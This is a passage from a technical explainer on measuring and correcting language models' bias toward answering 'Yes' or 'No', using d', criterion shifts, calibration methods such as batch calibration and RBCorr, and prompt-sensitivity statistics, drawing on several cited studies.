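The model that answers "Yes" to 95 and 45 has a lower worst-class accuracy than the two above it, but it separates the questions best and has the most to gain from a better threshold. The last row needs an adjustment because z is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual one is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of "Yes" answers and 1 to each number of questions, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction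 to models' refusals.

The 78% depends on the two spreads being equal, and they may not be. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured three models' confidence in their own written answers to factual questions. In all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, confidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. Yes/no margins may behave differently, but it is safer to treat the 78% as an estimate.

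An experimenter who has the margins can avoid part of the problem by computing the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a random true-yes question has a higher margin than a random true-no question. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) converts it into sensitivity with d' = √2 × z(AUROC), so the example's d' of 1.53 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86.

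In Laubrock's data, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its answers were almost uninformative and only the margins could show whether it distinguished the texts. In some conditions, the margins separated the texts in the wrong direction. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which means that human articles tended to get a higher margin for "AI" than AI articles did. A bias can't cause this, because it shifts every margin by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

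The criterion also depends heavily on the prompt. OLMo 2 labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI when the two options were in one order and none when the order was reversed. Telling the models that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, shifted the criterion in two thirds of Laubrock's 72 comparisons. c therefore has to be measured again whenever the prompt template changes.

### Rewording survey questions

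Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Five instruction-tuned models answered about 3,400 English questions on legal texts and questions about 755 German and 3,453 Polish contract clauses, each in five wordings. A neutral wording offered two descriptive options, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked for "Yes" or "No" to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?"

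In English, all five models gave more negative answers to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral one, with increases ranging from 31% to 203%. Four of the five also answered "No" to "Do you disagree…?" more often than they picked the negative option in the neutral wording. "No" to that question means agreement, so a model biased toward disagreement should have given it less often. Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "No", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

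Braun's counts support a narrower conclusion. This table converts them into shares of the English questions:

| Model | First option, neutral wording | "Yes", plain question | "Yes", "Do you agree" | "Yes", "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
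| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |
| *Correct share* | *49.5%* | *49.5%* | *49.5%* | *50.5%* |

The neutral wording always listed the option equivalent to "Yes" first, and most models chose that option far too often, so almost any other wording seems to shift answers toward "No" by comparison. Judged against the labels instead, three models answered "No" too often to the plain question and two answered "Yes" too often.

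A model that answers consistently gives opposite answers to "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", so its shares of "Yes" on the two questions should add up to 100%. They add up to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so those four lean toward "Yes". Confusion over "disagree" could account for some of this, especially for Llama-3.3-70B. The counts don't show a general preference for the word "No".

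The plain question did not shift answers in a consistent direction in the other languages. In Polish, it raised Gemma's negative answers from 144 to 916 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 1,892 to 1,334.

In the German results, high accuracy hides a bias. Only 37 of the 755 clauses were void. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43% with the neutral wording and 92% when asked "Is the clause void?" in German. With the second wording it found only four of the void clauses, and answering "No" every time would have scored 95%. Its d' rose only from about 0.3 to 0.5, while c went from −0.4 to 1.5, a shift toward "No". Accuracy improved mostly because the model said "No" to nearly every clause.

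### When the model lacks the knowledge

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether a model's bias toward "No" depends on what it knows. They tested four models on questions from seven datasets. To find out what each model knew, they let it reason and say when it didn't know, then sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly, wrongly or not at all. They posed each question both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two statements with the same content.

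Their basic measure, Δ, is accuracy on true-no questions minus accuracy on true-yes questions, which is 0.30 in the running example. Their negative bias score is half the difference between Δ for the yes/no form and Δ for the choice of statements. The subtraction is meant to isolate the effect of having to answer "No" from a general tendency to doubt the claim. The table gives Δ for the yes/no form, averaged over the datasets:

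| Model | Knows the answer | Has it wrong | Lacks the knowledge | Lacks it, may say "Unanswerable" | Lacks it, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

All four models leaned most toward "No" on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. On those questions, the negative bias score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Mistral is a partial exception, since it leaned toward "Yes" when it had the knowledge to answer and hardly leaned either way when it didn't.

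Allowing the answer "Unanswerable" removed most of the gap, because models replaced their "No" answers with it much more often than their "Yes" answers. On questions outside Qwen's knowledge, it replaced about 94% of its "No" answers and between 30% and 46% of its "Yes" answers. But it also replaced correct answers on questions within its knowledge, including 60% of its correct "No" answers and 9% of its correct "Yes" answers.

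Supplying a passage with the relevant facts also helped, reducing Llama's gap on unknown questions from 0.64 to 0.17. A simpler change was to print "(A) Yes (B) No" under the question and ask the model to choose. This usually reduced the gap and improved the answers for every model except Mistral.

Song and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning usually increases negative bias. On unknown questions, the score rose for three of the four models, but the gap in the yes/no form rose only for Mistral and GPT-4o. Qwen's score rose from 0.28 to 0.41 because reasoning removed its lean when choosing between statements, while its yes/no answers barely changed.

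One of their examples suggests how reasoning can produce a false "No" when a model treats missing evidence as evidence against a claim. Asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o first correctly answered "Yes". When it reasoned, it named the author, noted that it had no widely available information that he had studied there, and answered "No".

### Models that lean in opposite directions

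Hasan and colleagues looked for answer bias in questions that contain everything needed to answer them. Their 14,320 English prompts concern words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, then he is probably there, but this doesn't follow if he only might be there. They also negated the questions, for example by asking "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer. They tested 29 models, with reasoning switched off or set low where possible.

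Fifteen models did better on true-yes questions and fourteen on true-no questions. In the table, a positive lean means higher accuracy on true-yes questions, the opposite of the sign that Song and colleagues use:

| Model | Accuracy | Lean | Lower class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | −0.20 | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | −0.25 | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | +0.10 | 64.2% |
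| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7% | −0.60 | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | +0.73 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8% | +0.84 | 9.5% |

Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on their worse class (valid or invalid inferences). Hasan and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the models cannot reliably make these inferences, but a low score on one class may also come from a misplaced threshold for answering "Yes". On the questions without negation, DeepSeek-R1 32B accepted 95% of the valid inferences and rejected 35% of the invalid ones, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.3 with a strong bias toward "Yes". Llama 3.1 8B accepted 45% of the valid inferences and rejected 50% of the invalid ones, which is close to guessing, even though its worst-class accuracy is higher than DeepSeek's. Worst-class accuracy is a good warning sign, but it should be reported with d'.

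Negation made the problem worse but was not its main source. On the questions without negation, ten models scored above 50% on their worse class, compared with nine on the full set. The form of the negation had a large effect, though. Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid", and its yes rate rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. "Is it not correct that…?" is ambiguous in ordinary English because people often use it to invite agreement, so some of those "Yes" answers may be reasonable under that reading.

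Larger models were less biased on average in three of the four families that came in several sizes, but bias rose with size among the DeepSeek-R1 models. Song and colleagues also found no clear relation between size and bias. In their tests, GPT-4o had a stronger negative bias than the much smaller Mistral-7B.

### What a yes or no answer combines

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can't compute accuracy on each class. The experimenter can still check consistency, since a model that answers "Yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "No" to "Do you oppose?" Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a model could fail this test because it favors the word "Yes", an option's position, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Asking the question both ways doesn't distinguish these causes.

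Huang varied them separately over twenty moral dilemmas, eighteen of which form the main comparison. Ten models, run with different amounts of reasoning in 23 configurations, gave 1.35 million responses. For each dilemma, let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "Yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "No" endorses it. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull toward "Yes" = p₊ − p₋

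If a model endorses an action with probability 0.9 when endorsing it means answering "Yes" and 0.5 when endorsing it means answering "No", its stance is 0.4 in favour and its bias toward "Yes" is also 0.4. Huang measured this bias once with "Yes" printed first and once with "No" printed first. The average of the two measurements is the effect of the answer word, and half their difference is the effect of position.

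To isolate the preference for affirming, Huang replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels such as A and B, then varied which label meant yes, the order of the options and the direction of the question. Huang calls the remaining bias toward the affirmative option "verdict attachment".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, a pull of −0.91 when "Yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from position, so the pull would have been −0.49 with "No" first. The model favoured the word "No" and the last option, but it had no measurable preference for rejecting proposals, since its verdict attachment of +0.04 was indistinguishable from zero.

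GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse. Its yes/no pull was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a verdict attachment of +0.42, the largest of any configuration. Huang treats this as a bias that the usual test conceals. It matters less to someone who only uses yes/no questions, because the yes/no pull already includes any preference for affirming. If Luna's preference carries over from the neutral labels, a pull toward the word "No" must cancel it, and the bias would appear when the experimenter replaces "Yes" and "No" with letters.

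Reasoning reduced the largest surface effects but didn't remove answer bias in general. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes/no pull 0.70 closer to zero. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position effect nearly disappeared, but its word effect remained. Luna's yes/no pull stayed about the same, while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Reasoning seems to have helped more here than in Song and colleagues' results, but these models are newer and the questions ask for judgments instead of facts.

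Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used a separate model to classify the replies. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the classifications and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The stances correlated strongly with the tested models' numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that the tested models had fairly stable views that the yes/no format distorted.

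The comparison assumes that approving and opposing are exact opposites. A respondent who neither approves nor opposes could consistently answer "No" to both questions, and the method would count this as a bias toward "No". The estimates also rest on at most eighteen dilemmas, however many times Huang repeated them.

### Explaining the bias

Song and colleagues describe "No" as a shortcut that models take when they lack knowledge. A fixed threshold would produce a similar pattern. Suppose c is 0.5 on every question. When d' is 3, the model gets 84% of true-yes and 98% of true-no questions right, a gap of 14 points. When d' is 0.5, it gets 40% and 77% right, a gap of 37 points. The same bias affects more answers when the evidence is weak. Huang likewise found that bias in moral judgments was largest on dilemmas that left the model nearly undecided.

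The published figures for Qwen on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, imply that Qwen answered "Yes" to about 24% of true-yes questions and 2% of true-no questions when it knew the answer, and to about 2% and 1% when it didn't. That puts c at roughly 1.4 when Qwen knew the answer and 2.2 when it didn't. The rise favours the shortcut explanation but isn't conclusive, because c is measured relative to the spread of the evidence. If Qwen's margins vary less on unfamiliar questions, the same shift in the margin gives a larger c. Comparing the margins directly would distinguish the two explanations.

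"No" may also be a sensible guess in some settings. For example, if someone makes up a specific claim about an obscure person, it is probably false. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, guessing "no" is wrong half the time, so a habit that is reasonable elsewhere looks like a bias.

Another proposed explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Song and colleagues measured how much more attention three models gave to "No" than to "Yes" in the instructions. When they added the "Unanswerable" option, both this measure and the bias score fell in Llama and Qwen and rose in Mistral. But they didn't test whether changing the attention would change the answers. In one of the models, the measure was slightly lower on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer (5.71) than on those it had the knowledge to answer (5.88), so attention doesn't explain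 why missing knowledge affects that model's bias.

Some studies report that models say "Yes" too often and others that they say "No" too often, and both can be correct. Bhatt and Ivanova saw a moderate lean toward "No" in twelve models, whereas the 29 models in Hasan and colleagues' study split almost evenly. Within that study, the direction depended on the question. When asked whether something that will probably happen might happen, 28 models leaned toward "Yes", but only 13 did when asked whether two separately probable events will probably both happen, and the other 16 leaned toward "No". The direction also depends on the comparison. Braun's counts lean toward "No" against the neutral wording and toward "Yes" when the agree and disagree questions are combined. An experimenter therefore has to measure the bias on the same model, template and kind of question as the baseline, rather than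 take its direction from earlier studies.

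## Correcting the bias toward one answer

If a model leans toward "No", an experimenter can compensate by requiring less evidence for "Yes". The margin then has to exceed a reference point γ instead of zero:

answer "Yes" if margin > γ

A negative γ corrects a lean toward "No" and a positive γ corrects a lean toward "Yes". Guo and Yuan (2026) show in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that the common correction methods all take this form and differ only in how they choose γ.

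| Method | γ | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | median margin on the test questions | unlabelled test questions | half of the correct answers are "Yes" |
| Contextual calibration | margin when "N/A" replaces the question | one to three extra prompts | an empty input shows the same bias as a real question |
| Domain-conditional PMI | margin after a short neutral text | one extra prompt | the neutral text shows the same bias as a real question |
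| Batch calibration | mean margin on the test questions | unlabelled test questions | without bias, the margins would average zero |
| RBCorr | mean margin on a set with equal numbers of each answer | about 100 labelled questions | without bias, the margins on such a set would average zero |

Each method shifts every margin in a test by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change. A correction can recover accuracy lost to a misplaced threshold, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no.

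### Balancing the answers

The balanced threshold sets γ so that the model answers "Yes" half the time, as Burns and colleagues did for their baseline. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) describes an equivalent procedure. It renormalises the probabilities of "True" and "False" for each question, then answers "True" whenever the probability of "True" is at or above the median across questions.

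Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has these margins on six questions:

+0.4, −0.3, −0.6, −1.1, −1.5, −2.0

A threshold of zero gives one "Yes". The balanced threshold is −0.85, halfway between the third and fourth margins, and gives three. Which is better depends on the correct answers:

| Questions whose correct answer is "Yes" | Correct with γ = 0 | Correct with γ = −0.85 |
|---|---|---|
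| the first three | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| only the first | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The margins are the same in both rows, so an experimenter can't tell from them which threshold to use. Choosing one requires knowing the label split, the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". Balancing relies on this knowledge, which comes from outside the model. In the first row, two of the six correct answers depend on the experimenter knowing that the split is equal.

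If the assumed split is wrong, some errors are unavoidable. Let π be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and r the share that the model answers "Yes". The two can differ only if some answers are wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − |π − r|

In the second row, π is 1/6 and balancing sets r to 1/2, so at most 4 of the 6 answers can be correct, and the balanced threshold gets 4. In BoolQ as collected, 62% of the answers are "Yes", so balancing would limit accuracy to 88%. The best current models score higher than that with no correction.

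*Beyond Prompting* (2022) shows the effect with film reviews by removing more and more reviews of one class. One method it tests assumes the two classes are the same size. As the smaller class approached zero, that method's score (a form of F1 that here equals accuracy) fell toward 50%, as the formula predicts.

An experimenter who knows that the split is unequal can set γ to give the right share of "Yes" answers instead of half. *OTTER* (2024) generalises this to any number of answers using optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another.

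If the true split between yes and no answers is unknown, a low yes rate may not be a bias. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's average preference for an answer may reflect the real distribution of answers, so calling it a bias requires an assumption about that distribution. Without knowing the split, it is safer to report the accuracy at a threshold of zero, along with the AUROC if some labels are available.

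### Leaving the question out

Another approach is to see which answer the model prefers when there is no question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, call this contextual calibration. In their example, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a text, and the text is "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct this, they divide each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input and choose the answer with the larger result. For yes/no questions, this is the margin rule with

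γ = log p(Yes | N/A) − log p(No | N/A)

In the sentiment example, γ is log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. In practice, "Calibrate Before Use" averages the probabilities over three inputs with no content: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The paper compares the procedure to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguishes it from confidence calibration, which aims to match a model's confidence to its accuracy.

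The correction had mixed zero-shot results on two-answer tasks. On film reviews, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 71.4% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and from 71.6% to 75.8% for the largest GPT-3. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model rose from 44.8% to 49.5%, still no better than guessing, and the largest stayed at 57.8%.

The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In a test on film reviews with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

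The domain-conditional form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy for surface form competition, works in nearly the same way. It scores each answer y by

PMI(y) = log p(y | question) − log p(y | neutral text)

so γ is the margin after the neutral text. Contextual calibration keeps the whole template and replaces only the question, whereas the neutral text is usually just the end of the prompt. On RTE, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 from 56.0% to 64.3% but lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter version from 55.2% to 48.7%.

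Holtzman and colleagues' BoolQ results suggest that some of these changes have little to do with understanding the question. They also chose answers from the neutral text alone, which gives the same answer every time. This scored 62.2% for two sizes of GPT-3, so the neutral text favoured "Yes", the more common correct answer, in those models. It scored 37.8% for the other two, where the neutral text favoured "No". The correction shifts each model away from the answer its neutral text favours. It moved the 2.7-billion-parameter model toward "No", and accuracy fell. It moved the largest model toward "Yes", and accuracy rose slightly, but a shift toward the more common answer can raise accuracy even when it is arbitrary.

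An empty input can also introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both texts, they match, so the model tends to conclude that one supports the other. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%. Filling the template with random words from the dataset instead gave 65.6%, which was still worse than no correction. A template that asks whether a document supports a claim also has two parts, so it could have the same problem.

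### Averaging over the test questions

Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the bias from real questions instead. Their method, batch calibration, subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of M unlabelled questions, so that

γ = (1/M) Σ margin(question i)

On the six invented questions, the mean margin is −0.85, the same as the balanced threshold. If the last margin were −5.0 instead of −2.0, the median would stay at −0.85, but the mean would fall to −1.35 and the fourth answer would change to "Yes". A few extreme margins can therefore distort batch calibration.

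The mean is a better threshold than the balanced one when the margins form two well-separated groups of unequal size. Suppose 62 of 100 questions have margins close to +3 and the other 38 have margins close to −3. The mean is about 0.7, which lies between the groups, so no answer changes. The balanced threshold would change twelve answers from "Yes" to "No". This may be why batch calibration barely changed the large PaLM 2's score on BoolQ, from 90.0% to 90.1%, whereas a balanced threshold could not exceed 88% on the usual split.

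Across 13 tasks, with one solved example per class in the prompt, batch calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. But on two tests of whether sentences or questions are paraphrases, it lowered the large model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

About ten unlabelled questions were enough for a good estimate. The method can also update γ as new batches arrive, but early questions then get a less stable correction than later ones. An experimenter who does this should shuffle the questions first, because a file that groups together all the questions whose correct answer is yes would distort the early estimates.

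Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that fits a bell curve to the scores of each class and puts the threshold where the curves cross. The method doesn't assume an equal split, but it needed more than 500 unlabelled questions to become stable. On BoolQ, it lowered the large model's average accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%.

Guo and Yuan compared corrections on five newer models with eight to nine billion parameters, using balanced test sets and prompts with eight solved examples. They varied the label words, and in 45 of 86 settings the model gave the same label to at least 80% of the inputs, with accuracy near chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration roughly balanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. Of the other nine, contextual calibration repaired one. None of the corrections they tried helped in the remaining eight, which suggests that the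 margins there held little information about the correct answer.

They also found that, in the most severe cases, contextual calibration failed in all 18 settings where the margin on the empty input was less than 55% of the average margin on real inputs. It succeeded in four of the five settings where this ratio was 80% or more. When the ratio is low, most of the bias appears only on real inputs, so an empty input can't reveal it.

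*TriCalRAG* (2026) reports worse results for batch calibration. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small judged whether excerpts from computer logs showed a fault, using four datasets in which half the excerpts did. In five of the eight zero-shot settings, the model gave one answer more than 85% of the time. Contextual calibration reduced this to three settings, but batch calibration increased it to six. Subtracting the mean can leave more than 85% of the margins on one side only if they are very skewed, so extreme values may be responsible. A median threshold would have balanced the answers, but not necessarily improved them.

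There is little evidence on the newest models. Hasan and colleagues suggest that corrections of this kind could often remove the biases they found in 29 models, but they did not try any.

### Using labelled questions

*RBCorr*, the February 2026 study by Bhatt and Ivanova, estimates the bias from a small labelled set that contains equal numbers of true-yes and true-no questions. It corrects each answer's log probability by subtracting its mean over the n questions in that set:

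corrected log p(y | x) = log p(y | x) − (1/n) Σ log p(y | question i)

The labels serve only to balance the set, so the test questions can have any split. In the six-question example with only one true-yes question, the average margin is +0.4 for true-yes questions and −1.1 for true-no questions. Weighting the two classes equally puts γ halfway between these averages, at −0.35, and the model gets five of the six right. That is one more than with the balanced threshold but one fewer than with no correction, because the halfway point is not always the best threshold.

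Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with two sizes per family and a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Besides yes/no questions, they used tests with three and four options. They tried labelled sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size, and found that 100 questions gave most of the benefit.

They compared RBCorr with two other corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prompts contained two solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. The table gives the yes/no datasets, with changes in percentage points:

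| Dataset | Version | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| bAbI (short reading puzzles) | base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI | instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
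| COMPS | instruction-tuned | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EWoK (everyday situations) | base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| EWoK | instruction-tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Correction raised the base model's accuracy on bAbI from 59.0% to 87.9%, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 86.6% to 88.7%. The gap shrank from 27.6 points to 0.8, so nearly all of the base model's apparent weakness came from its threshold. Before correction, the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions, which limits accuracy on a balanced test to 59%. It reached that limit, so it was right almost every time it gave the rarer answer.

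The gains were much smaller for the instruction-tuned version on every dataset, with no gain on COMPS. Correcting only one of two models may therefore reverse their ranking.

RBCorr beat batch calibration by at most 2.4 points and lost to it once, by half a point. The test sets were balanced, so an unlabelled batch was close to balanced too, and the labels added little. They should help more when the test set has an unequal or unknown split.

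Bhatt and Ivanova then tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They changed the model, the prompt format or the dataset, one at a time, and estimated each correction from 500 labelled questions. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction estimated in the new setting.

| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
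|---|---|---|---|
| Model, within a family | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |
| Dataset, same number of options | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |

The 80% criterion is strict, especially where the target's own correction gained little, but the averages support the same conclusion. On average, corrections borrowed from another model or prompt format did not improve accuracy and slightly increased the bias. These figures include the three- and four-option tests, so the rates for yes/no questions alone may differ. It is still safest to estimate γ again whenever the model, template or dataset changes.

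### When a corrected baseline is still zero-shot

A baseline that uses contextual calibration or domain-conditional PMI is still zero-shot as long as the experimenter chooses the empty input or neutral text without looking at the resulting accuracy. Neither method uses anything from the dataset, and both work even if there is only one question.

Zhou and colleagues also call batch calibration zero-shot, because it needs no labels. A balanced threshold needs none either. But with both methods, the answer to one question depends on which others are in the batch, and the balanced threshold also uses the label split. We can reasonably call these baselines zero-shot if the experimenter reports how they set γ and how they knew the split. Experimenters know the split in a benchmark they have balanced, but usually not for questions from real users, so accuracy with a balanced threshold may overstate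 how well the model would do in use.

A baseline corrected with RBCorr is not zero-shot, even if the prompt contains no solved examples, because RBCorr estimates the parameter γ from about 100 labelled questions. A fair comparison with a probe would give the probe the same labels. *Beyond Performance* (2024) needs no extra labelled questions because it estimates the bias from the solved examples already in the prompt. It removes each example in turn and has the model answer it. The method is few-shot because it depends on those examples.

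Labels can also affect the result through the choice of correction. An experimenter who tries all five corrections and reports the one with the highest test accuracy has used the test labels, even if none of the five needs them. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that prompts chosen using only the few examples the model was supposed to have barely beat random ones and did much worse than prompts chosen with additional labelled examples. Experimenters can avoid using test labels this way by choosing the correction before looking at any test accuracy and reporting the uncorrected result next to the corrected one.

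## Measuring how much the wording matters

Accuracy measured with one prompt template depends on the template as well as the model. Prompt sensitivity is how much the answers or accuracy change when the template is reworded without changing its meaning. If it is large, a probe may beat the baseline only because the experimenter chose a poor wording, and rewording the instruction may change which of two models scores higher.

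### Running several templates on the same questions

To measure prompt sensitivity, an experimenter writes several templates with the same meaning and runs each of them on the same questions with the same readout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 400 questions and that the correct answer to half of them is "Yes":

| Template | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | [question] Answer Yes or No. | 70% |
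| B | Answer Yes or No: [question] | 70% |
| C | Question: [question] Is the answer Yes or No? | 73% |
| D | Reply to this question with Yes or No. [question] | 71% |
| E | [question] (Yes/No) | 61% |

The mean is 69%, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points and the worst case is 61%. The mean estimates what a typical template would give, and the worst case shows how misleading one unlucky choice of template could be.

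None of these figures shows how many individual answers change, so the experimenter also needs a flip rate. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, compare a base prompt with K rewordings and define two quantities for each question i:

flip(i) = 1 if any rewording changes the answer, otherwise 0

flip rate(i) = (number of rewordings that change the answer) / K

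The share of questions whose answer changes under at least one rewording grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording changed the answers to a random 5% of questions, three rewordings would flip 14% of questions and twelve would flip 46%. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about medical images, uses this measure. On 500 of its questions, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the share of all pairs of wordings that disagreed. Both measures ranked the models in the same order, but the pairwise share is easier to compare between studies that use different numbers of rewordings.

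A low flip rate is not enough, because a model that always answers "No" never flips. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had Llama-4 Maverick judge whether a patient's records supported a clinician's instruction. When they optimised the prompt for stability as well as accuracy, the flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, but accuracy also fell, from 63% to 53%. A drift toward one answer could produce this pattern, so the yes rate should be reported with the flip rate.

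### Separating the spread from sampling error

Some of the spread between templates would appear even if they were all equally good, because a test contains a limited number of questions. At 70% accuracy on 400 questions, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 2.3 points

This is the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. It isn't the right yardstick for comparing templates, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together. Only the questions on which two templates disagree can separate them. Let b be the number that only one template gets right, c the number that only the other gets right, and n the total. Then

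difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

share of questions on which they disagree = (b + c) / n

If the two templates are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(b + c) / n, where b + c is the number of questions on which they disagree and n is the total number of questions. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points if the templates disagree on 80 of them and 0.7 points if they disagree on 8. A two-point gap could easily be due to chance in the first case but would be good evidence of a real difference in the second.

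The same reasoning covers a whole set of templates. If they are equally good and each pair disagrees on a share D of the questions, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about

√(D / 2n)

With D at 20% and n at 400, this is 1.6 points. The standard deviation in the example is much larger, at 4.6 points, but template E accounts for nearly all of the excess. The other four templates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so there is no evidence that C is better than A.

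### How equal scores can hide different answers

Templates A and B both score 70%, but they could have got there like this:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 200 true-yes questions | 120 | 160 |
| Correct on 200 true-no questions | 160 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Yes rate | 40% | 60% |

If B raises every margin by the same amount, 80 answers change from "No" to "Yes". Half of these changes correct an error and half introduce one, so accuracy stays the same. The templates differ only in their answer bias, so a balanced threshold would make their answers identical. The flip rate is therefore worth computing before and after bias correction.

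Flips that remain after correction come from an interaction between template and question, in which a template helps with some questions and hurts with others. Sadrieh (2026) measured this interaction on four models from two families in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. On average, it accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and on some tasks it accounted for more than 70%. A template was rarely the best or the worst on every example.

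Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variation in a different way. Let p(i) be the share of prompt versions with which a model gets question i right. The variance in correctness is the sum of

item part = variance of p(i) across questions

wording part = average of p(i) × (1 − p(i))

For templates A and B, p(i) is one half on 20% of the questions and 0 or 1 on the rest. The wording part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is 24% of the total, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Romanou and colleagues found a share of about half for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their prompt versions included typos and stray characters, which is a harsher test than rewording an instruction. They also ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the models' replies counts as an effect of wording.

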